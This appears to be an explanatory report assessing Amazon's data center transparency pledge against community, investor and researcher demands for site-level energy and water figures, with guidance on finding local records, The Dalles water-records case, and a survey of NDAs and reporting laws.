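Some Amazon employees pushed for the one-year moratorium on data centers that Seattle, where the company has its headquarters, enacted in June 2026, according to TechYes' *Amazon data centers water use* (2026). Fortune (2026) covered members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice who had spoken out at the city's hearing. In November 2025, the group had published an open letter asking Amazon to power all its data centers with 100% local renewable energy. The group also wanted employees who aren't managers to take part in working groups on AI.

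Amazon published its first worldwide water total within days of the Seattle vote. The timing may be a coincidence, and the total didn't address what the employees had asked for, because a data center can use very little water and still run on gas.

The employee group had also joined a national campaign. The Sierra Club (2025) published an open letter to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft arguing that utilities had decided to keep coal plants open and build new gas plants because of growing demand from data centers. The League of Conservation Voters and the consumer group Public Citizen signed it too. To test this claim against Amazon, readers would need to know how much electricity its data centers take from each utility, which a worldwide total can't show.

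Investors have asked for both data and plans. Tessie Petion, who handles Amazon's relations with sustainability-minded investors, said in a March 2026 interview with AWS's Brandon Oyer that they wanted to understand how the company was managing its growth alongside its energy and water use (Amazon, 2026). Some shareholders had gone further in 2025 with a proposal that, according to As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech’s AI Power Race Threatens Credibility*, was among the first to challenge a company over the climate risks of the AI boom. Amazon's shareholders voted it down. The groups behind a new round of proposals at big tech companies in 2026 argued that building clean energy soon would also protect companies from delays to new gas and nuclear plants.

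A yearly electricity total would help these investors because they could compare it with the output of Amazon's clean energy projects. But it wouldn't provide the strategy they asked for. In September Hurst admitted that the company is still working out how to reach net zero by 2040, Harder reported.

Latitude Media reported that researchers, including de Vries-Gao in his January study, asked for finer detail. Other scientists wanted independent studies of data centers' water and energy use, according to a BBC report relayed by InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026). Critics in that report also counted the water used to generate electricity and make computer chips.

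Campaigners against secrecy wanted new laws. In July 2026, Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* set out how states could stop tech companies from abusing non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). On 21 September, eleven days before Amazon's announcement, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a ban on all government NDAs (Gladstone, 2026, *National Enviro Group Calls for Ban on All Government Non-Disclosure Agreements*). The environmental activist Erin Brockovich had said that the complaint she heard most about data centers was lack of transparency. According to InternetUA, she described projects that companies announced only after getting permits.

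Osmonbekov reported that officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, object to Amazon's plan for an 800,000-square-foot project on a former George Washington University campus. In a March poll, only 35% of Virginians said they would be comfortable with a new data center there. AWS's water total for Virginia doesn't show how much Amazon already uses in Loudoun or how much the new project would add.

### The demands against the pledge

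The table sorts these demands by kind. It also includes two practical questions that don't come from a particular campaign: water use on the hottest day, which a water utility needs to plan for, and exhaust from backup generators, which matters to people who live next to them.

| Demand | Who wanted it | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly energy and water totals | Investors, researchers | Met | Amazon has promised both, though it hasn't settled exactly what they cover |
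| Use at each site | Researchers, neighbors | Not met | The pledge doesn't promise any local figures |
| Water on the hottest day | Water utilities | Not met | The pledge covers yearly use |
| Source of the water | Communities short of drinking water | Unclear | Amazon said in August that it supported reporting this, but the pledge doesn't mention it |
| Indirect water use | Researchers, critics | Not met | Amazon's water figures have always left it out |
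| Expected use before approval | Tucson residents | Not met | The report will cover only sites that are already running |
| An end to NDAs | Campaigners, residents | Partly met | Amazon has stopped using them with government agencies, but hasn't said whether it released those that had already signed |
| Local renewable power | Amazon employees | Not met | Amazon will report a carbon-free share, but hasn't promised to use local renewable power |
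| Cleaner backup generators | Neighbors | Partly met | New sites will meet the strict Tier 4 standard, but older sites don't have to, and Amazon hasn't promised to report how often generators run |
| Outside verification | Scientists | Not met | Amazon hasn't promised an outside review of the figures |
| Binding rules | Campaigners | Not met | The pledge is voluntary |

Judging the pledge by the number of demands it meets would be unfair to Amazon, because some demands matter more than others and no rival meets all of them either. Amazon could also meet several of them without changing the pledge. If its first report gave figures and water sources for each site, it would meet two of the demands that matter most to host towns.

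The critics' request to know the source of the water is the easiest for Amazon to meet, and disclosing it would often help the company. AWS has used reclaimed water in Loudoun County since 2018, when it worked with the local utility to change a permit, according to Amazon's Virginia fact sheet (2026). A resident who saw only total water use might assume that it was all drinking water.

### Is efficiency the better measure?

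Oyer prefers efficiency to totals. He told Latitude Media that if a company can do more with less, "then that is the best way to scale up". He has a point, because someone has to do the computing and it's better to do it in a building that wastes less water.

But a town still needs to know the total, because a large data center can use a lot of water even with a low WUE. In its Indiana fact sheet, Amazon gives a WUE of 0.01 liters per kWh, the level it designed its data centers there to achieve. Project Rainier, its campus in the north of the state, has a planned capacity of 2.2 gigawatts. If its computers drew that much power all year, they would use about 19 billion kWh, and at a WUE of 0.01 the campus would need just under 200 million liters of water. That is about ten times the 20 million liters that the invented data center from the start of this report withdraws in its first year, even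 though that data center's WUE of 0.20 is 20 times as high.

Rainier is also a reason to report water use on the hottest days separately. Oyer told Amazon's sustainability site that the campus will use water for only 2% to 3% of the year. That keeps yearly use low, but nearly all the demand will come in a few hot spells.

AWS withdrew an average of about 66,000 gallons of water a day across Indiana in 2025. If nearly all of it went to cooling, every site followed Rainier's pattern, and cooling ran for eight hours on each hot day, it would have run on only 22 to 33 days that year. On each of those days, the sites would have needed about 730,000 to 1.1 million gallons, or 11 to 17 times the daily average. The real peak may be lower because some of the water goes to other uses, but only Amazon or the local utility can say by how much.

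Actual water use per kWh may also differ from the design figure. At 0.01 liters per kWh, the 92 million liters that AWS withdrew in Indiana in 2025 would correspond to about 9.2 TWh of IT electricity use, an average of more than one gigawatt over the year. That seems high for sites where computers were still being installed, so actual water use per kWh was probably above the design level. Yearly electricity and water figures for each campus would show whether it was.

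### Do data centers use little water?

Matt Garman wrote in his October post that data centers account for about 0.5% of the water that US industry uses directly, and that American golf courses use about 200 times as much water as all of Amazon's data centers. Amazon also said that lawns and gardens use more than 1,300 times as much (Quartz, 2026).

These comparisons are a good answer to the claim that data centers are taking all of the country's water. If anything, they understate Amazon's case, because they compare American golf courses and lawns with Amazon's data centers worldwide. But the industry's water use is growing. According to Latitude Media, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed 17 billion gallons in 2023 and projected that this could nearly double by 2028.

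The comparison is less reassuring for a county with many data centers. The US has roughly 16,000 golf courses, so by Amazon's figures an average course uses about 86,000 gallons a day. That is more than six times the 13,000 gallons that Garman gave as the upper limit for Amazon's average data center, so a town with one such data center would have little to fear. But at that limit, the 38 data centers in Spotsylvania County, Virginia, that have contracts for reclaimed water would together use nearly as much as six golf courses, and the local utility needs to plan for that. National comparisons don't help it plan, because water saved in other states doesn't add to its supply.

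Amazon's golf course comparison also covers only direct water use, so it doesn't answer questions about indirect use. Meta put its own indirect use at about 24 times what its data centers consumed on site.

Commercial or security concerns might justify withholding some technical details about a site, but not its yearly totals. Meta publishes those totals for each of its sites, even though it faces the same competitors and many of the same threats.

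### Do local benefits answer the critics?

Amazon's other response is that the critics' concerns go beyond data centers. Shannon Kellogg, who works on public policy at AWS, said in July that calls for moratoriums often reflect wider questions about affordability, growth and infrastructure (Lexington Institute, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26*, 2026). This has some merit, and the $1 billion Built Together fund addresses some of them. Amazon also says it has already spent more than $1 billion over three years in communities where it has many data centers, and that it holds open houses there (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash*, 2026).

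Some of the benefits are large. In Oregon, Amazon is paying 96% of the cost of two projects that will replace groundwater with water from the Columbia River. Its data centers will use only about 5% of the combined capacity, Oyer said on Amazon's site. In Mississippi, the utility Entergy plans to spend another $300 million on its grid, using revenue from Amazon and other large customers. Indiana Michigan Power has announced lower base rates for a similar reason. A town could reasonably decide that such benefits are worth more than a detailed water report.

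But a town can't judge whether it has a good deal without knowing what it gives up. The Oregon figure shows that Amazon can forecast a site's share of a local water system and is sometimes willing to publish it. It could do the same for every new data center. Garman has also promised "transparent reporting on outcomes" for the grants that Built Together makes in each community. If Amazon can report those outcomes, it should also be able to report how much water its data centers used in each community.

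The cause of rising electricity prices is harder to settle. Garman mainly blames old grids that needed investment before the new demand arrived. InternetUA reported that an independent monitor had named data centers as the main cause of a 76% rise in prices over a year on the country's largest grid. Both explanations could be true in different states. A worldwide energy total won't show how much of the new demand on the largest grid comes from Amazon, but a total for each grid would.

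### Reactions since October

Stand.earth, an environmental group, called Amazon's announcement "a drop in the bucket" and pointed to the Pecos gas plant, though it thought ending NDAs would help transparency. In a later petition, *Tell Amazon to stop the GW Ranch Gas plant*, it asked Amazon to add a promise of no new fossil fuels to the Data Center Commitment. Most of the plant isn't built yet, so Amazon could still power the later phases with something other than gas.

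In January, Stand.earth (2026) made a similar complaint about Microsoft's plan for its data centers, objecting that Microsoft was asking communities to "just trust us" and hadn't mentioned renewable energy. Amazon's pledge is somewhat better on the second point, since Amazon promises to publish a carbon-free share, but without an outside review readers will still have to trust its figures.

Google and Meta soon made promises of their own, and by 23 October both had said they would open their data center plans to more scrutiny, according to *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* (Cooter, 2026). April Lipscomb, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told WSB-TV in November that people across Georgia and the rest of the country "really have been demanding more transparency". The station's reporting had focused on agreements involving Google and Microsoft.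 If all four companies now compete to look open, a town negotiating with Amazon can ask it for the kind of site figures Meta already publishes.

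## Finding the energy and water use of one local site

Amazon doesn't publish energy or water figures for individual data centers, but public bodies hold records on each one. The table lists these records in the order a resident or official should try them, starting with the one most likely to show actual use.

| Record | Who holds it | What figure it gives | What can keep it from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
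| Water bills and supply contracts | City water department or water district | Water delivered each month, and the most the utility has agreed to supply | Trade-secret claims; a private water company may not have to answer records requests |
| Water rights and discharge permits | State water agency, sewer authority or state environmental agency | The most a site may pump, and how much it drains away | A site that buys all its water from a utility has no water right of its own |
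| Power contracts and rate filings | Power utility and state utility commission | Contracted capacity in megawatts, but seldom actual use | Commissions often let utilities black out large customers' terms |
| Air permits for generators | State or regional air agency | Number and size of generators, and the emissions allowed | The application may name only a developer |
| Tax-break agreements | County, city or state development agency | Investment and jobs, sometimes limits on cooling or water | Many states let officials keep negotiations confidential |
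| Zoning and building approvals | Planning department or county commissioners | Forecasts of water and power use | Officials may never have asked for them |

Few of these files use the name Amazon. In Texas, for example, the company registers its buildings under Amazon Data Services, Inc., so it helps to search by street address as well.

A request to the water utility should cover monthly deliveries to that address over several years, with drinking water and reclaimed water listed separately, and the highest daily delivery if the meter records it. The request should also include the supply contract, which may be harder to get. WSB-TV received a copy of Google's agreement with the water authority in Douglas County, Georgia, with many pages blacked out. The redactions covered water usage and requirements, according to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments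 on data centers* (2026).

If a site pumps its own water, the state may have a record of it. Minnesota, for instance, requires a permit and a yearly report from anyone who pumps more than 10,000 gallons a day or 1 million gallons a year. Discharge records can also help, because minerals stay behind when water evaporates. Suppose the invented data center drains 5 million liters a year with 800 milligrams of dissolved minerals per liter, and the town's supply contains 200:

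5 million liters × (800 ÷ 200) = 20 million liters withdrawn

This estimate is rough, since operators add treatment chemicals, and it works only if nearly all the discharge is cooling water.

Power records usually show only the most electricity a site could use. A contract for 100 megawatts allows at most 876 million kWh a year, and the site may use much less, especially in its first years. The 80% minimum in Indiana Michigan Power's tariff doesn't help narrow the estimate, because it applies to what a customer pays, not what it uses. Residents served by a city-owned utility can request the actual use under public-records law, which generally doesn't apply to private utilities.

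Air permits give a second estimate of the same ceiling. If a permit lists 50 backup generators of 2.5 megawatts each, and the operator keeps one spare for every four it expects to run, the site needs about 100 megawatts at its peak. The federal Clean Air Act prevents agencies from treating emissions data as confidential, so these permits are harder to withhold than power contracts. The estimate will be too low if the operator backs up only part of the site or relies on batteries.

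Tax breaks and zoning approvals give local officials the most leverage before construction, while the company still needs them. Commissioners in Floyd County, Texas, have little power to regulate a proposed Amazon campus valued at more than $1 billion. They want any tax-break agreement to require air cooling, which would reduce demand for groundwater, according to RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development*. Air cooling will probably use more electricity, so the county should also ask for a forecast of electricity use.

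Commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, required AWS to supply information on water use before they would approve a 21-building data center. They voted 3 to 0 on 26 May to let it proceed, though residents wanted more transparency and more time to review the plans, according to the Star-Telegram's *‘We have to follow the law.’* A county in this position could also require the company to report its actual use every year. If the county made this a condition of a tax-break agreement, it could take back some of the money when the company didn't report.

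### How The Dalles released Google's water records

The Oregonian needed nearly 15 months to find out how much water Google used in The Dalles, Oregon. The City of The Dalles' *Settlement Agreement* (2022) shows that the newspaper's owner asked on 24 September 2021 how much water the city had delivered the year before to Design LLC, the name on Google's account. The city refused to say. It then sued the newspaper, arguing that Google's water use was a trade secret and exempt from Oregon's public-records law, according to The Daily Astorian's *The Dalles settles public records lawsuit over Google’s data centers* (2022).

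Moss (2022) reported in *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* that Google paid more than $100,000 toward the lawsuit. Mayor Richard Mays said the company had worried that competitors would learn how it cools its servers. Google then changed its mind, and the city settled on 13 December 2022. Courthouse News reported that the city agreed to hand over ten years of figures and release new ones every year.

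| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's water use in The Dalles (million gallons) | 233.3 | 279.8 | 355.1 |

Google's water use in The Dalles had risen by 52% in two years. *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* (Rogoway, 2022) reports that it had nearly tripled over five years, to more than a quarter of all the water the city used. By 2024, Google's share had reached a third. Google used about 1.34 billion liters in 2021, nearly 50% more than AWS withdrew in all of Oregon in 2025.

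The Blaze gave a lower figure for 2021, 274.5 million gallons. This is probably the water consumed rather than withdrawn, because it is 77% of the 355.1 million gallons, and Google's data centers worldwide consumed about 78% of the water they withdrew in 2025. A company and a utility may give different figures for this reason, so it helps to check before accusing either of an error.

A resident who can't get one customer's bills can also check the utility's long-range plan for supply set aside for a large user. OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) reported that the city's 2024 water plan set aside at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, the same amount that Google uses. Mays says the city would be expanding its reservoir even without Google.

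After the settlement, Google said it would no longer claim site-level water use as a trade secret at any of its US data centers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose attorney represented The Oregonian. The redactions in Georgia suggest that some supply contracts are still not fully public. Because the case settled, no court decided whether a data center's water use is a trade secret, so another city or company could still argue that an Amazon site's water use is one.

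### Working out one Amazon site

Amazon is planning a $10 billion campus called Project Eagle near Boling, Texas, about 60 miles southwest of Houston. The company has released few details, according to CRE Daily's *Amazon's $10B Houston Data Center Project Hits Snags*, but Texas has a public register of large building projects. An entry from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026) lists Amazon Data Services as the owner of the 189,060-square-foot Building K, which will cost an estimated $300 million and is due to be completed on 1 September 2027. BIC Magazine found entries for Buildings A to D with the same size and cost.

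If Amazon hasn't skipped any letters, it plans at least eleven buildings totaling about 2.1 million square feet. The register entries don't include energy or water use, but Amazon's averages allow rough estimates. Two of the estimates below scale down AWS's 2025 water total and likely electricity use by floor space (2.1 million of its 57 million square feet).

| Estimate for eleven buildings | Calculation | Result per year |
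|---|---|---|
| Water, by number of buildings | 11 × 13,000 gallons a day × 365 | 52 million gallons (198 million liters) |
| Water, by floor space | 9.4 billion liters × 2.1 ÷ 57 | About 345 million liters |
| Electricity, by floor space | 50 to 90 TWh × 2.1 ÷ 57 | 1.8 to 3.3 TWh |

The first water estimate uses Garman's upper limit for Amazon's average data center. It is lower than the second because Project Eagle's buildings are much larger than average. The electricity estimate could easily be too low, since AI equipment fits more computing into each square foot.

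The cooling method matters far more than either adjustment. If Amazon used closed-loop chillers, as it does around Phoenix, the campus would need almost no water for cooling. If the campus used as much water per kWh as Amazon's Northern California sites, it would withdraw about 1.1 billion liters a year, more than the 914 million liters AWS withdrew across Oregon in 2025. At Amazon's average rates, it would use between a fifth and two-fifths of that Oregon total.

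Project Eagle wasn't built in 2025, so no state figure for that year could include it. The first figure to cover a full year of its operation would be for 2028 at the earliest. CRE Daily reported that Amazon still needed county permits before construction could move forward, so the county had a chance to ask which cooling system Amazon would use and how much water the site would need on the hottest day.

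Residents can check local records for sites already running against Amazon's state figure. In Oregon, 2025 water deliveries to all AWS sites should total roughly 242 million gallons, apart from any water the sites pump themselves. The records might show more if they include construction water, which Amazon leaves out of its total, or less if some deliveries went through a landlord's account.

### What Amazon's NDA promise covers

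CRE Daily reported that officials in Wharton County, which includes Boling, signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) about Project Eagle with VisionFirst Advisors, a consulting firm that has worked with Amazon before. Amazon's promise covers only its own NDAs, so it may not cover this one.

Amazon's earlier NDAs may also still be in force. Leaders in Richmond County, North Carolina, signed some before Amazon announced a data center there in June 2025, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). They and officials in Pima County, Arizona, which signed an agreement with AWS in 2023, should ask Amazon for a written release before assuming they are free to speak. A county can also change its rules to prohibit such agreements, as Pima County has since done.

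Ending an NDA lets officials talk, but it doesn't change which documents they have to release. Novaknown noted that public-records law already overrode the Pima County agreement. The dispute in The Dalles was over an exemption in public-records law. Even if Amazon dropped all its NDAs, it could still ask a utility to treat its water use as a trade secret.

Microsoft acted earlier than Amazon and went further. In *Putting communities first* (2026), posted on 18 March, it said it would stop using NDAs with local governments and was looking for active ones around the world so that it could end them. It later told WSB-TV that this included agreements with municipal utilities, according to Focal News. But Microsoft will still try to keep trade secrets out of public records where the law allows, and will keep using NDAs when it buys land, Wisconsin Public Radio reported.

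| | New NDAs with governments | Existing NDAs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Stopped | No stated plan to end them |
| Microsoft | Stopped with local governments | Ending them |
| Google | Says it will eliminate them | Not clear |
| Meta | Under review | Under review |

Microsoft says it used NDAs to protect commercial information and address security questions at the start of a project. Developers also argue that NDAs help avoid breaches of insider-trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. These arguments apply mainly while a company is choosing a site. But Anita Verma-Lallian, a developer with data center projects in Arizona, told Huamani (2026), in *'It's impossible to build without them'*, that hiding a company behind a code name "raises people's suspicion".

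Just before Amazon dropped the practice, Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle about their use of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), according to Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). His letters, dated 29 September, asked about agreements that hide details of proposed projects, including public subsidies and exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws. The committee's Democrats argued in *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026) that these NDAs keep people from learning how much water and energy a data center would need and whether their bills might rise.

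Amazon announced its new policy three days after the letters. Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026) gave Raskin some of the credit and reported that he had since questioned Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about NDAs for projects in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. But three days is very little time for a large company to change a policy, and Microsoft had changed its own in March. Raskin wrote as a member of the minority party, which can ask companies for answers but can't subpoena them on its own.

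### Reporting that the law requires

Under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024, Amazon already has to report figures for each qualifying data center in Europe to a European database every year. The public can't see the figures for individual sites, because the Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the European Union. American rules and proposals vary much more.

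| Rule | Who reports | What | At what level | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center reporting scheme (2024) | Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power | Energy, water, renewable energy and reused heat | Each site | Only country and EU totals |
| California's SB 253 (2023) | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Greenhouse gas emissions | Whole company | Yes |
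| Texas's SB 6 (2025) | New power users of at least 75 megawatts | Backup generators and duplicate requests for power | Each site | No, the report goes to the utility |
| California's AB 93 (vetoed in 2025) | Data centers | Expected water use, then actual use | Each site | The water supplier would have received it |
| Virginia's HB 1601 (vetoed in 2025) | Proposed sites of at least 100 megawatts | Expected noise, and effects on water if the locality asked | Each site | Through the local approval process |

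None of the US laws in the table gives a town the yearly energy and water use of its own data center. AB 93 would have come closest, because a California city with its own water department would have received a forecast and then actual figures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without knowing their full effect on businesses and consumers.

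The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026) pointed to two other measures, a bipartisan House bill and a ban in Pennsylvania, that target data center NDAs. These could let officials speak more freely, but a ban on NDAs doesn't by itself require anyone to measure or publish water use.

In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, which collects the federal government's energy statistics, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Like data center operators, miners run large buildings full of computers. An industry group and a mining company sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the normal public comment period. The agency dropped the survey within weeks and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it announced pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and Northern Virginia.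 It usually publishes survey results as totals, so even a permanent national survey might not help a town learn about one site.

A legal duty to report would prevent Amazon from stopping after a bad year. It would also make every company use the same definitions, so readers could compare Amazon with Google without first working out whether each counts water withdrawn or water consumed. A law could also cover landlords and smaller operators that have made no promises. But it helps residents only if they can see the results. Someone who lives near a Meta data center can learn more about it from the company's voluntary report than a European can learn about a nearby Amazon site from Europe's mandatory scheme.

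Companies object mainly that detailed figures would help competitors and that reporting takes work. The objection about competitors is stronger for electricity than for water. It is hard for Amazon to object to the work, since it meters its sites and already reports on many of those in Europe. A state that wanted a reporting law could start by requiring the water figures that Amazon endorsed in August for each site.
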